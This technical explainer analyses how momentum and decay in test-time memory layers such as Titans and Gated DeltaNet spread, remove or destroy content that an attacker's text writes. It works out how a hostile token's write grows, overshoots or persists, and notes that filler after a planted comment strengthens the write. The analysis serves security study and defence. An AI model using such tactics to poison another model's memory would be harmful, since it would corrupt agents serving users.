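# Momentum and Adaptive Forgetting in Test-Time Memory: How They Spread, Remove or Destroy What an Attacker Writes

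## Memories that a model rewrites as it reads

Test-time memory is the part of a language model that changes while the model reads. Most of a model stays fixed after training and is the same for every user and document. Some designs add layers that each hold a fixed-size store of numbers, called the memory state, and rewrite it at every token (a word or a piece of one). Later outputs depend on that state. The tokens may come from a web page that an AI agent opens or an email that it summarises, for example, so a stranger's text can change the memory just as the user's can.

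How much the memory's state can change depends on the layer's update rule, especially its momentum and decay. Momentum keeps applying a token's write after the token has passed. Decay shrinks what the memory already holds, so it can remove the user's text as easily as an attacker's. Engineers introduced both to make better use of a small memory.

### A matrix instead of the text

The standard language model, the transformer, works without such a store. Its attention layers keep two vectors (lists of numbers) for every token read so far: a key, which serves as an address, and a value, which is the content at that address. At each new token, the layer computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with every stored key. The work for a whole text therefore grows with the square of its length, and the storage grows with every token. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, gives the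 storage for a single layer in the configuration of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Full attention over 32,000 tokens takes 512 MiB, and a common memory-saving variant takes 128 MiB. A recurrent memory layer takes 1.05 MiB for a text of any length.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) explains that the saving comes from rearranging a sum. If the weight that attention gives to an earlier token j is the dot product of its key kⱼ with the query q, the output is the sum of vⱼ(kⱼ·q) over all earlier tokens. Factoring out q gives (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q. The matrix in brackets does not contain the query, so a layer can add each token's contribution to it and then discard the token. Ordinary attention applies an exponential to the dot product, which prevents this rearrangement, so "linear attention" drops or approximates the exponential.

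A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose a sentence gives a door code, and the layer turns it into the key k = (1, 0) and the value v = (2, 1). (In a real model, the vectors have a hundred or so entries, and nobody could read the code off them.) Writing the pair into an empty memory means storing the matrix vkᵀ, whose rows are (2, 0) and (1, 0). Reading means multiplying that matrix by a query. The query (1, 0) matches the key and returns the stored value, (2, 1). The query (0, 1) is at right angles to the key and returns (0, 0). The query (0.6, 0.8) lies between them and returns (1.2, 0.6), which is the stored value scaled by 0.6, the query's overlap with the key.

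### From plain addition to the gated delta rule

Write M for the memory state, with a subscript t for its condition after token t. The simplest rule adds each new pair to what is there:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Its weakness appears with the second pair. If the door-code memory also stores the value (0, 5) under the key (0.6, 0.8), the old query (1, 0) returns (2, 4) instead of (2, 1), because 0.6 of the new value leaks into the answer. Only keys at right angles to each other avoid this, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that collisions become inevitable once the text is longer than d tokens. The layers in Olmo Hybrid run 30 separate memories side by side, each with keys of 96 dimensions, so each memory can hold only 96 pairs without leakage, while a text may contain many thousands of tokens.

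One remedy is to let old content fade. Mamba-2, an earlier recurrent design, multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 before it adds the new pair:

Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here aₜ is the retention factor, the fraction of the memory that the layer keeps at token t. With a retention factor of 0.99 at every token, about 37% of the original contents remain after a hundred tokens. Every stored pair shrinks by the same proportion, whether or not it will be useful later.

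DeltaNet takes the other route and corrects one address at a time. Its delta rule first reads what the memory returns for the current key and then writes only the difference from the new value:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The write strength βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference between the stored and new values the layer writes. Keys have length 1 in these layers. If the memory returns (2, 1) for the door and a new token brings the value (0, 5) for the same key, a write strength of 1 makes the memory return (0, 5). A write strength of 0.5 moves it halfway, to (1, 3), whereas plain addition would give the meaningless sum (2, 6). Content stored at keys at right angles to this one stays unchanged. At full strength, the delta rule stores the latest pair exactly but can change the answers for overlapping keys: writing (0, 5) to the key (0.6, 0.8) would change the answer for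 the door from (2, 1) to (1.28, 3.64).

Gated DeltaNet, the design that Yang and colleagues proposed, puts decay and correction together:

Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − aₜMₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer first shrinks the whole memory, then corrects what the shrunken memory returns for the current key. With a retention factor of 0.9 and a write strength of 0.5, the door's value of (2, 1) shrinks to (1.8, 0.9) and then moves halfway to (0, 5), which gives (0.9, 2.95). Every other value ends at nine tenths of its former size, unless its key overlaps with the door's, in which case the correction changes it too.

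The case for combining the two comes from a recall test in which Yang and colleagues hid one key-value pair in a long filler text and asked models of 1.3 billion parameters for the value. A memory of this kind has to forget something, and the best rule depends on how much there is to forget. With 8,000 tokens of repetitive synthetic filler, which left little else to store, DeltaNet answered 98.8% correctly, Gated DeltaNet 91.8%, and Mamba-2, which had let the pair fade, 30.4%. With 4,000 tokens of real essays as filler, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2%, and DeltaNet, which has no way to clear out clutter, 18.6%.

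### Titans: surprise, momentum and decay

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) treats the memory as a small neural network that keeps training while the model reads. The network M should return the value vₜ when it receives the key kₜ, and its error on the current token is the squared distance ℓ = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖². The gradient of this error with respect to the memory's weights, ∇ℓ, gives the direction of change that increases the error, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces it. *Titans* calls this gradient the token's "surprise".

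For a matrix memory the gradient is 2(Mkₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ, so it measures how far the memory's answer lies from the new value. If the memory returns (2, 1) for the door and the text repeats (2, 1), the surprise is zero. A new value of (2, 2) produces a gradient of size 2, and (0, 5) one of size 8.9. *Titans + MIRAS*, the Google announcement by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), illustrates the idea with a banana peel that turns up in the middle of a financial report. High surprise marks the input as "important or anomalous" and gives it priority for storage. But a large prediction error is equally consistent with an important fact, a typing mistake and a sentence that somebody planted on purpose.

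The full Titans rule has two lines:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = aₜMₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

In the first line, xₜ is the current token as the layer receives it, and the step size θₜ scales that token's gradient. S is the momentum buffer, a running sum of earlier gradients that the layer stores separately from the memory. The carry-over gate ηₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the buffer the layer keeps at this step. The second line shrinks the memory by multiplying it by the retention factor, then adds the entire buffer.

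Without momentum (ηₜ = 0) or decay (aₜ = 1), a matrix memory follows the delta rule with a write strength of 2θₜ. The first step of the door example therefore comes out as before. With θ = 0.25 and an empty buffer, a new value of (0, 5) moves the memory's answer from (2, 1) to (1, 3). The result differs at the next token. If that token has no surprise and the carry-over gate is 0.8, the buffer still holds 0.8 of the previous write. The layer adds this to the memory, which moves the answer for the door to (0.2, 4.6) even though the token that caused the change has passed.

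This behaviour is intended. Behrouz and colleagues explain that the gradient can become very small after a few surprising steps, so a memory that followed only the gradient would miss what comes right after a big surprise. They describe the carry-over gate as a way to control how much carries over, with a value near 1 where a token belongs with the tokens before it and near 0 where the context changes.

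Two design details affect any calculation with these equations. To train on long texts in parallel, Titans processes tokens in chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk from the memory as it stood when the chunk began, so a token's gradient does not reflect updates from other tokens in the same chunk. The memory can also sit in different places in the model. In the arrangement called "memory as a context", attention mixes a segment of text with what the memory returned for it, and the layer then writes the output of attention into the memory. Untrusted words therefore reach the memory only after they have been blended with their surroundings.

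### One letter with two meanings

The two papers use the letter α for opposite things. In Titans, it is the fraction of the memory that the layer forgets, while in Gated DeltaNet it is the fraction that the layer keeps. An α of 0.95 therefore erases nearly all of the memory in Titans but preserves nearly all of it in Gated DeltaNet. The letter S can also confuse readers, because Yang and colleagues use it for the memory itself. The symbols in the left column avoid both problems.

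| Symbol | Meaning | In Titans | In Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | memory state | M | S |
| a | retention factor, the fraction kept | 1 − α | α |
| S | momentum buffer | S | none |
| η | carry-over gate of the buffer | η | none |
| θ or β | how strongly the current token writes | θ | β |

### Where the gates get their numbers

The layer computes a, β, η and θ afresh from each token it reads, so an operator doesn't choose them. Cerruti and colleagues give the write strength as βₜ = σ(w·xₜ), where w is a list of weights from training and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A dot product of 2 gives a write strength of 0.88, and a dot product of −2 gives 0.12. The weights don't change once the model is in use, but whoever supplies the token supplies xₜ and so determines βₜ.

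These formulas contain no information about who wrote the token. Behrouz and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, and training adjusted the gates to help predict the next token in those pages. A gate that learned to open on a phrase will open on it whether the phrase appears in a user's instructions or a stranger's email. In deeper layers, however, xₜ already reflects earlier text through the layers below, so a commercial model also trained on conversations with markers for user and system turns might become somewhat sensitive to source. That sensitivity would be a by-product of training, which the equations do not guarantee.

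Yang and colleagues also note, in discussing speed, that older recurrent networks computed their forget gates partly from the current content of the memory. Modern ones use only the input, which lets the hardware process many tokens at once. Within a layer, a token that produces a low retention factor therefore does so whether the memory holds clutter or an important instruction.

### Measuring what untrusted text changes

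Memory-write exposure is how far untrusted tokens can change what the memory returns later. Measuring it takes two runs of the same model. In one run, the model reads trusted text, then the untrusted tokens, then more trusted text. In the other, it reads only the trusted parts. Both memories then receive the same query, and the difference between their outputs is the effect of that particular untrusted text. The exposure is the largest effect an attacker can produce by choosing the text.

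The difference comes from planted content and lost content. Suppose the memory returns (2, 1) for the door's key (1, 0), and one untrusted token arrives under the gated delta rule with key (0, 1), value (3, 3), write strength 1 and retention factor 0.5. The query (0, 1) now returns (3, 3) instead of the clean run's (0, 0), which is planted content, or an implant. The query (1, 0) returns (1, 0.5) instead of (2, 1), so half of the door code is lost. Input that mainly causes loss is a flood, even if it is only a few tokens long. One token can do both kinds of damage, as here, and an attacker who overwrites the door's own key does both at a single address.

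For a matrix memory, the division is exact as long as the keys, values and gates of the remaining tokens stay the same. The final state is then the old state, shrunk and partly erased, plus the sum of the later writes, so each part of the difference comes either from the untrusted writes or from damage to the earlier contents. When the memory is a network with several layers, as Titans allows, the final state is not such a sum, and the two runs can only be compared. This is also true of a whole model, because a changed output in a lower layer alters the keys, values and gates in the layers above it.

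Reading any text, even harmless text, makes the memory fade a little. A third run, which replaces the untrusted tokens with harmless text of the same length, separates the loss the attacker causes from the loss that any text would cause.

### How long the memory lasts

The state normally lasts for one sequence. In Merrill and colleagues' definition of the layer, it starts as a matrix of zeros, and a new conversation starts from zeros again. An implant disappears with the state, unlike a change to the model's weights. But current models accept sequences of a million tokens, enough for an agent to read many web pages in one session.

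The effect outlasts the session only if somebody saves the state and loads it again. One ordinary reason to do so is to avoid processing the same opening text twice. Alibaba charges less for such cached input to its flagship model Qwen4-Max, according to a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). To skip the opening text, a model with recurrent layers presumably needs a saved copy of the state at the point where that text ends. Reusing the copy after an identical opening adds no more than rereading the text would. The risk arises when an application saves a state after untrusted text has gone into it and then loads that state in another session or for another user.

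### Which models use these layers

Gated DeltaNet is now used well beyond research models, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen family. All the Qwen models described here are hybrids that mix recurrent layers with attention layers, which can access earlier tokens directly.

| Model | Gated DeltaNet layers to attention layers | Kind of attention | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 to 15 | full | open |
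| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 to 16 | full | open |
| Qwen4-Max | 3 to 1 | sparse | closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 30 to 10 | sparse | open |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 3 to 1 | full | open |

The figures for Qwen3.5 come from Qwen's model cards. Qwen3.8-Max, released with open weights in August 2026, enlarged the same architecture, according to PyTorchKR. 杨 (2026) reports in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* that three of every four layers in Qwen4-Max, released on November 16, 2026, are Gated DeltaNet layers. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba is not releasing the model's weights. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in early December, is the first Qwen4 model that outsiders can download and inspect.

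The attention layers in the Qwen4 models are a less reliable backup for the recurrent memory than the word "attention" suggests. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), a small indexer scores the earlier tokens in groups of four and passes at most 512 groups to the attention computation. Each query therefore reaches about 2,048 of up to 1,048,576 tokens, or about 0.2%. These sparse layers can still recover from the text what the recurrent memory has lost, but only if the indexer ranks the right group high enough.

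Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI, differs from the Qwen models in the term that erases old content. Merrill and colleagues double the write strength in that term, so a write can reverse the sign of the content stored at a key, not just shrink it. Kimi Linear, which they also list among the large hybrids, uses a variant of the rule with a separate retention factor for each dimension of the key.

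None of these designs has a momentum buffer. Titans-style momentum has so far appeared in small research models. Behrouz and colleagues tested sizes from 170 million to 760 million parameters, and in its December 2025 announcement Google reported experiments but did not name a product that runs on Titans. No company is publicly known to have released such a product since. This is weaker evidence of absence for closed models than for open ones, because developers of closed models seldom publish the design of their layers.

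## How momentum carries a hostile input past its own tokens

The effect of momentum on a hostile input follows from the two lines of the Titans rule by simple arithmetic. The result does not quite match the reason the Titans paper gives for using momentum.

Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can vanish after a big surprise, which could leave later details unrecorded. They compare it with human memory, in which one startling moment can hold a person's attention long enough for them to remember the whole episode, including the dull parts.

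Momentum comes from ordinary training, where it carries a network's weights across flat stretches of the loss (the error that training reduces). The loss function changes little there from one step to the next, so continuing in the old direction usually helps. A memory layer has a new loss at every token, because each token brings its own key and value. Continuing in the old direction therefore writes the old token's content again, under the old token's key. If that token came from an attacker, the layer repeats the attacker's write while it reads later tokens.

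### One hostile token, n tokens later

Call the hostile token's gradient g, and suppose for now that the gates stay constant: a retention factor a, a carry-over gate η and a step size θ. When the layer reads the hostile token, it puts −θg into the buffer and adds the buffer to the memory. At the next token the buffer still holds −ηθg. The memory shrinks its own copy to −aθg and then receives the buffer, so it now contains −(a + η)θg. One token later it contains −(a² + aη + η²)θg. After n further tokens the bracket has n + 1 terms, and the formula for a geometric sum turns them into

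influence coefficient = θ(aⁿ⁺¹ − ηⁿ⁺¹) / (a − η)

This is the coefficient of the hostile gradient in the memory n tokens later. If a = η, the formula becomes θ(n + 1)aⁿ. Without momentum, the coefficient is θaⁿ, which shrinks from the start.

With a = 0.99 and η = 0.9, and with θ left out because it multiplies every entry alike, the numbers are these:

| Tokens since the hostile one | With momentum | Without momentum | Ratio |
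|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.56 | 0.95 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 6.46 | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 7.84 | 0.79 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 6.60 | 0.61 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 4.03 | 0.37 | 11.0 |
| 239 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 11.0 |

The write keeps growing for about 24 tokens after the hostile one, roughly the length of a long sentence, and peaks near 7.8 times its initial size. Decay then shrinks it, but its size relative to the same write in a memory without momentum keeps rising toward a/(a − η) = 0.99/0.09 = 11. About 240 tokens after the attack, the memory still contains as much of the hostile gradient as it did right after the hostile token.

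That factor of 11 depends heavily on the carry-over gate. It is about 2 with a gate of 0.5 and about 25 with a gate of 0.95. Some versions of momentum multiply each new gradient by 1 − η, which would cancel most of the gain, but the published Titans rule does not.

The coefficient doesn't include the hostile write's effect on later gradients. Later tokens compute their gradients from a memory that already contains the write, so their updates may counteract it. The formula also applies when the memory is a neural network instead of a matrix. It still gives the exact multiple of g in the network's weights, since both lines of the rule only scale and add weights. It doesn't give the change in the network's output, which need not be proportional to the change in the weights.

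### The same result as a larger value

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, reach nearly the same formula from a different starting point. They study layers that train a small network while the model reads. They prove that such a layer's output has the form of linear attention if the small network's last layer is linear and has no bias term. In this form, the query multiplies the sum of a starting matrix and one key-value product for each token so far. Each product uses an effective value gᵢ in place of the token's original value vector, where gᵢ is minus the step size times the gradient of the loss with respect to the small network's output.

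Their Theorem 5.3 adds momentum. The effective value of token i becomes

gᵢ × (1 + ηᵢ₊₁ + ηᵢ₊₁ηᵢ₊₂ + …)

with one further term for every token read since. The proof writes the buffer at each step as a weighted sum of earlier gradients, substitutes this into the weights, and then swaps the order of summation so that all the copies of one token's gradient stand together. With a constant gate of 0.9 the bracket climbs towards 10.

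This is the influence coefficient for a memory without decay, since the theorem has no decay term. Adding a retention factor of 0.99 lowers the amount of hostile gradient in the memory but raises the ratio from 10 to 11. The part of the write that waits in the buffer escapes some of the shrinking, because the retention factor acts on the memory alone. (For the same reason, clearing the memory does not clear the buffer.)

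In the theorem, momentum changes only the coefficient on each token's contribution. Liu and colleagues describe this as "remixing" earlier contributions into one value, which is a little misleading because each token keeps its own key and gradient in the equation.

It is less certain how far this applies to Titans. In a memory with several layers, momentum also acts on the layers below the last one, which shifts the effective keys and queries. And under a squared-error loss, gᵢ depends on what the memory returned at the time, so enlarging an early write changes the later ones. The two designs that Liu and colleagues tested, LaCT and ViTTT, avoid the second problem by using a loss based on the dot product of the network's output and the value, so the output gradient is minus the value, whatever the memory holds. Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to Titans but postponed testing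 this until an implementation became available.

### Does momentum store what comes after a surprise?

In their Google announcement, Behrouz and colleagues write that momentum captures relevant later information "even if those tokens are not individually surprising". The conclusion of *Titans* similarly describes a memory that stores surprising tokens and tokens close to them. This is a claim about the neighbours of a surprising token, and the update rule can be checked against it. Putting the two lines together for the token after the surprise gives

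Mₜ₊₁ = aMₜ + ηSₜ − θ∇ℓ(Mₜ; xₜ₊₁)

The neighbour's own write is the last term, and the buffer does not appear in it.

Suppose a hostile token has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 5). The next token has the key (0, 1) and the value (3, 3), and the memory already returns (3, 2.9) for that key, so the error is 0.1 in the second coordinate. The layer writes a fraction θ of that error whether the momentum buffer is full or empty. The buffer adds another portion of (0, 5) under the hostile key, so a query for (0, 1) returns the same answer with or without the hostile token's momentum.

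The momentum buffer also carries the neighbouring token's write forward, as it does every token's. But with constant gates, that write grows by the same factor whether the preceding token was highly surprising or an ordinary one, such as a comma.

The verbal account could still be partly true of a trained model, for reasons that have little to do with the momentum buffer. Titans passes its keys and values through a short convolution that blends each token with the few before it, so a dull token's key and value may already carry traces of a surprising token just before it. If the two tokens' keys overlap, the write carried over from the surprising token also changes what the memory returns for the dull token's key, although it moves that output towards the surprising token's value and away from the dull token's own. The carry-over gate could also learn to stay high throughout a passage, which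 would enlarge everything written early in it. The benchmark gains from momentum are compatible with all of these possibilities.

Under the equations, a startling phrase does not help an attacker store a dull instruction placed just after it, although the verbal account implies that it would. Momentum strengthens the memory's record of the startling phrase, but how strongly the instruction is stored depends only on its own error. To persist, the instruction itself has to conflict with what the memory returns for its key.

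### Later text sets the carry-over gate

A hostile token determines its own gradient and step size. It also determines η at its own step, but that gate acts on the buffer left by earlier tokens. The token can therefore cut short the user's most recent write, but the text that follows determines how long its own write continues.

With gates that vary, the influence coefficient becomes a sum over the moments at which a portion of the write could have moved from the buffer into the memory:

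θ₀ × Σ (η₁ … ηⱼ)(aⱼ₊₁ … aₙ), for j from 0 to n

A portion of the hostile write that waits in the buffer for j tokens is multiplied by those tokens' carry-over gates, then by the retention factors of the remaining tokens. *MDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent sum for Momentum DeltaNet, which adds momentum to Gated DeltaNet. Momentum DeltaNet applies the write strength β when the buffer enters the memory, so each later token's β also scales the hostile write. Titans adds the full buffer to the memory at every step.

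With the earlier retention factor of 0.99 and open-gate value of 0.9, the coefficient 24 tokens after the attack depends on when the gate closes. If the very next token closes it (η = 0), the coefficient is 0.79, the same as without momentum. If the gate never closes, the coefficient is 7.8. If the attacker's page runs on for ten more tokens that keep the gate open, and the user's first word then closes it, the coefficient is 5.6. Closing the gate stops the growth but does not remove what has already reached the memory, so a short tail of attacker text secures most of the gain before the user's words have any effect. An attacker therefore gains more by adding a sentence of filler after a hostile comment than by leaving the comment on the last line of the document.

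According to its designers, the gate should fall towards 0 when the context changes, and the end of a web page looks like such a change, so there is some hope that momentum stops there. There is little evidence on whether trained gates behave this way at the boundary between a page and a user's question. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) plots the gates of a trained Titans-style memory over time in a game where an agent receives a series of instructions, waits, and then repeats them in order. The paper reports that the memory learns which information to keep by chance. That gives no particular reason to expect gates to fall at document boundaries, but it is weak evidence because the game contains no documents and no attacker.

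Momentum DeltaNet gives later text less control over the momentum buffer, because its carry-over gate has a floor that prevents any single token from emptying the buffer, however sharply the context changes. Huang and colleagues set this floor between 0.14 and 0.37 in the versions they compared, and training diverged when they removed it.

### Overshoot

So far the coefficient has measured multiples of a gradient. What a query returns depends on how those multiples compare with the value that the token was meant to store, and here it helps to fold the factor of 2 in the Titans gradient into θ, as Behrouz and colleagues do in deriving the chunked form of their rule. The step size is then the fraction of its error that a token writes. (The step size of 0.25 in the door-code example, which moved the answer halfway, is 0.5 on this scale.)

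Suppose the memory initially returns nothing for the hostile key, and the hostile token carries the value v. Suppose also that θ = 0.3, η = 0.9, every later key is orthogonal to the hostile one, and the memory itself does not decay. After the hostile token, the memory returns 0.3v for the hostile key. The momentum buffer then adds 0.27v at the next token, 0.243v at the one after, and so on. The returned value exceeds v at the third later token and 2v at the tenth, and it approaches 3v.

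Later tokens don't correct the overshoot, because each token's error depends on what the memory returns for its own key, and the overshoot doesn't change that. The write adds up to θ/(1 − η) times the target, so an isolated write overshoots whenever θ exceeds 1 − η. A retention factor of 0.99 lowers the peak to about 2.35v, after which the surplus fades with everything else in the memory.

A value three times the proper length can distort what the memory returns even if the layer normalises its output, as many of these layers do. Normalising fixes the output's length but keeps its direction, so the extra length is harmless for a query that matches the hostile key alone, but most queries overlap with several keys. Suppose a query overlaps by 0.8 with a legitimate key that stores (1, 0), and by 0.6 with the hostile key that stores (0, 1). The memory returns (0.8, 0.6), in which the legitimate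 content dominates. After a threefold overshoot it returns (0.8, 1.8), which normalises to about (0.41, 0.91), and the hostile content dominates.

If every later token instead repeats the hostile key and value, the overshoot becomes part of their error, and their writes counteract it. The answer climbs to 1.78v at the fourth repeat, falls to 0.44v at the tenth, and then oscillates towards v. In Huang and colleagues' general analysis of this behaviour, momentum turns the memory into a second-order system, which can oscillate while it settles, like a weight on a spring.

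A single correction works less well than a series of them, because momentum carries the correction too. Suppose 24 unrelated tokens follow the hostile one, and then one token pairs the same key with the value zero. The memory returns about 2.8v by then, so the correcting token writes −0.84v. After enough further unrelated text, momentum has increased that correction tenfold, and the memory returns about −5.4v. A layer with these gates would corrupt its own contents on ordinary text whenever a key reappeared after a gap. Training should therefore push θ well below 1 − η, and a trained model may never show the threefold overshoot on text like its training data.

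Momentum DeltaNet has a restriction of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that unrestricted gates could make training fail numerically, so they cap the write strength at 1 minus the retention factor. With a retention factor of 0.99, the cap is 0.01. At that cap, if their separate scale on the gradient is at its average of 1 and the carry-over gate is 0.9, an isolated write peaks at about 8% of its target.

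How much later tokens correct an earlier write also depends on the loss. The dot-product loss of LaCT and ViTTT has no error term, so a later token with the same key adds its own value and removes nothing. TTT-Linear, another design that trains a linear memory as it reads, uses a squared error but first normalises the memory's prediction, which weakens the correction. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, tested how much the correction matters by deleting the part of the update that comes directly from the memory's current prediction. On 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, this raised the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a 760-million-parameter model from 12.77 to 13.15. Freezing the memory altogether raised it to 54.18. The model therefore relied heavily on its writes but only slightly on this explicit form of correction. However, the test covered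 only one novel and did not set contradictory facts against each other. The published Titans loss is a plain squared error without this normalisation, so its correction term is at full strength.

### Repeats inside one chunk

The calculations above update the memory token by token. With the chunked gradients that Titans uses, a token repeated sixteen times within a chunk is equally surprising each time.

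Suppose sixteen tokens share one key and the value v, the memory starts empty, θ is 0.1, and there is no momentum or decay. If the memory processes the tokens one by one, each writes a tenth of the remaining error, and together they store 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 0.81, of v. If it processes them as one chunk, each token's error is v, so each writes 0.1v and together they store 1.6v. With a carry-over gate of 0.9 added to the chunked case, the memory returns 8.7v at the end of the chunk, and the momentum buffer can add another 7.3v if no later token uses that key.

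The next chunk starts from the inflated value, so tokens with the same key can correct it there. Without momentum, sixteen more repeats bring 1.6v down to 0.64v, and a further sixteen raise it to 1.22v. If a chunk boundary splits the original sixteen repeats into eight and eight, the total is 0.96v, just short of v, so an attacker who cannot tell where chunks begin cannot count on reaching 1.6v. In real text, the keys of repeated words also vary with the words around them, so each repeat adds only in proportion to the overlap between keys.

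Without momentum, a chunk of identical tokens stores a total of θ times its length, so longer chunks make the problem worse. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt Titans from its published description and typically divided the input into chunks of 32 to 128 tokens. If a memory measured surprise once per chunk of that length, a step size of θ = 0.1 would store between 3.2 and 12.8 times the target. A model trained with long chunks would presumably learn smaller steps.

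Huang and colleagues criticise this kind of chunking because tokens within a block cannot interact and performance degrades as the blocks grow. Their own algorithm also processes tokens in parallel, but it rearranges the arithmetic to give the same result as the token-by-token rule. The inflated repeats therefore come from measuring surprise at the start of the chunk, and a designer can remove them while keeping both momentum and parallel training.

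### Step sizes in trained models

All these figures come from published equations, with gate values picked for illustration. The gate values that training produces in Titans are not public, and Di Nepi and colleagues had no official code to work from in 2025.

The nearest measurements come from Hu, who recorded the step size times the squared length of the key in two released TTT-Linear models, which have no momentum. In a plain delta rule, this product is the fraction of the error that one token's write corrects. The median for each layer lay between 0.0014 and 0.042 in the 760-million-parameter model and between 0.0013 and 0.021 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, far below the 0.1 and 0.3 used in the examples. With a carry-over gate of 0.9, an isolated write overshoots only if the step size exceeds 0.1. Without momentum, a full chunk in these models, 16 identical tokens, would store at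 most 0.67 of the target at the largest of these medians.

Overshoot looks unlikely for a typical token if a Titans model learns steps of similar size. But the medians come from a novel, and an attacker can look for the tokens with the largest steps. Hu also cautions that the product does not fully describe an update in TTT-Linear, because of the normalisation. Small steps also do not reduce the amplification from momentum. At the gates used above, a token that writes 1% of its error without momentum reaches 7.8% with it, and an attacker who repeats a sentence gains in the same proportion. This would be offset only if the model learned smaller steps because it had momentum, and nobody has published a comparison of learned step sizes with and without momentum.

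Huang and colleagues measured how far the memory moved from one token to the next during generation. At most steps, it moved further in Momentum DeltaNet than in Gated DeltaNet or in Comba, a similar design without momentum. This is consistent with writes continuing to change the memory after their tokens have passed, but the test used ordinary text and the measure does not separate old writes from new ones.

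No published experiment appears to measure momentum's effect under attack. The closest is in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), where injected text badly impairs a model's ability to retrieve earlier information, even when the model is told to ignore that text. Mamba's layers have no momentum buffer, so the result concerns the ordinary recurrence.

A proper test would compare two models that were trained alike except for momentum and read the same planted text. Switching off the carry-over gate in a finished model would take less compute, but the result would be hard to interpret because the rest of the network has adapted to the gate. Experiments with reversed updates show how much such adaptation can matter. When Hu reversed the direction of every memory update in the finished 760-million-parameter model, its perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,596.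 But when Liu and colleagues trained LaCT from scratch with reversed updates, its perplexity was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version.

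## When momentum weakens an attack, and what removing it costs

Momentum is also said to have the opposite effect, damping any single odd gradient. Huang and colleagues give this as one reason for building Momentum DeltaNet. They argue that plain gradient descent is sensitive to noise because it follows each gradient as it comes, while accumulated gradients can "attenuate noise" and smooth the updates. If a hostile token counts as noise, momentum should protect the memory from it. Whether it does depends mostly on how strongly each new gradient enters the buffer.

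### Momentum as an average

Titans scales each new gradient only by its step size. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), a paper on optimisers for ordinary training, starts from another common form, which also scales the new gradient by one minus the carry-over gate. In the notation used here:

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − (1 − η)θ∇ℓ

With η = 0.9, the buffer is nine parts old content to one part new gradient, which makes it a running average instead of a running sum. Every influence coefficient shrinks to a tenth of its value under the Titans rule. With a retention factor of 0.99, a single hostile write then develops as follows:

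| Tokens since the hostile one | Running sum (Titans) | Running average | No momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.46 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 7.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 6.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 4.03 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Under averaging, the outlier peaks at 0.78 times the initial size of a plain write, and it stays weaker than the plain write for the first 24 tokens. After that it is slightly stronger, by a factor approaching 1.1 (a tenth of the factor of 11 under the Titans rule). Averaging therefore protects an answer the model gives within a sentence of the attack, but not one it gives a page later.

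With a constant gate, the two forms are the same rule with a different step size θ. If training with momentum produces a θ one tenth as large as training without it would, a Titans model in effect computes a running average. At these gate values, momentum weakens a single hostile write at every distance only if training makes θ more than eleven times smaller. If θ is between about eight and eleven times smaller, the write peaks lower but lasts longer. With any smaller reduction, momentum raises both the peak and the tail. The equations allow all three outcomes, so finding out which one occurs requires reading θ from trained models.

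The case for averaging is weaker when the gate varies from token to token. Suppose the update rule multiplies each gradient by 1 − ηₜ, where ηₜ is the gate, and the hostile token produces a gate of 0. Its gradient then enters the buffer at full strength. If the next tokens hold the gate at 0.9, the write grows to 7.8 times its initial size, exactly as in Titans. An attacker who can find tokens with those gate values can therefore make the buffer act as a running sum again. A fixed gate would prevent this, but the memory could no longer drop its momentum when the context changes.

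### A lone outlier and a repeated sentence

Averaging helps in ordinary training because the useful part of the gradient points the same way from step to step and the noise does not. With gradients of size 1 and a gate of 0.9, the unscaled buffer grows to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if the gradients all point in one direction. If their directions are unrelated, only their squared sizes add up, and the buffer's typical size is √(1/0.19), or about 2.3. Momentum therefore amplifies a consistent direction more than four times as much as unrelated ones, even when an attacker supplies the consistent direction.

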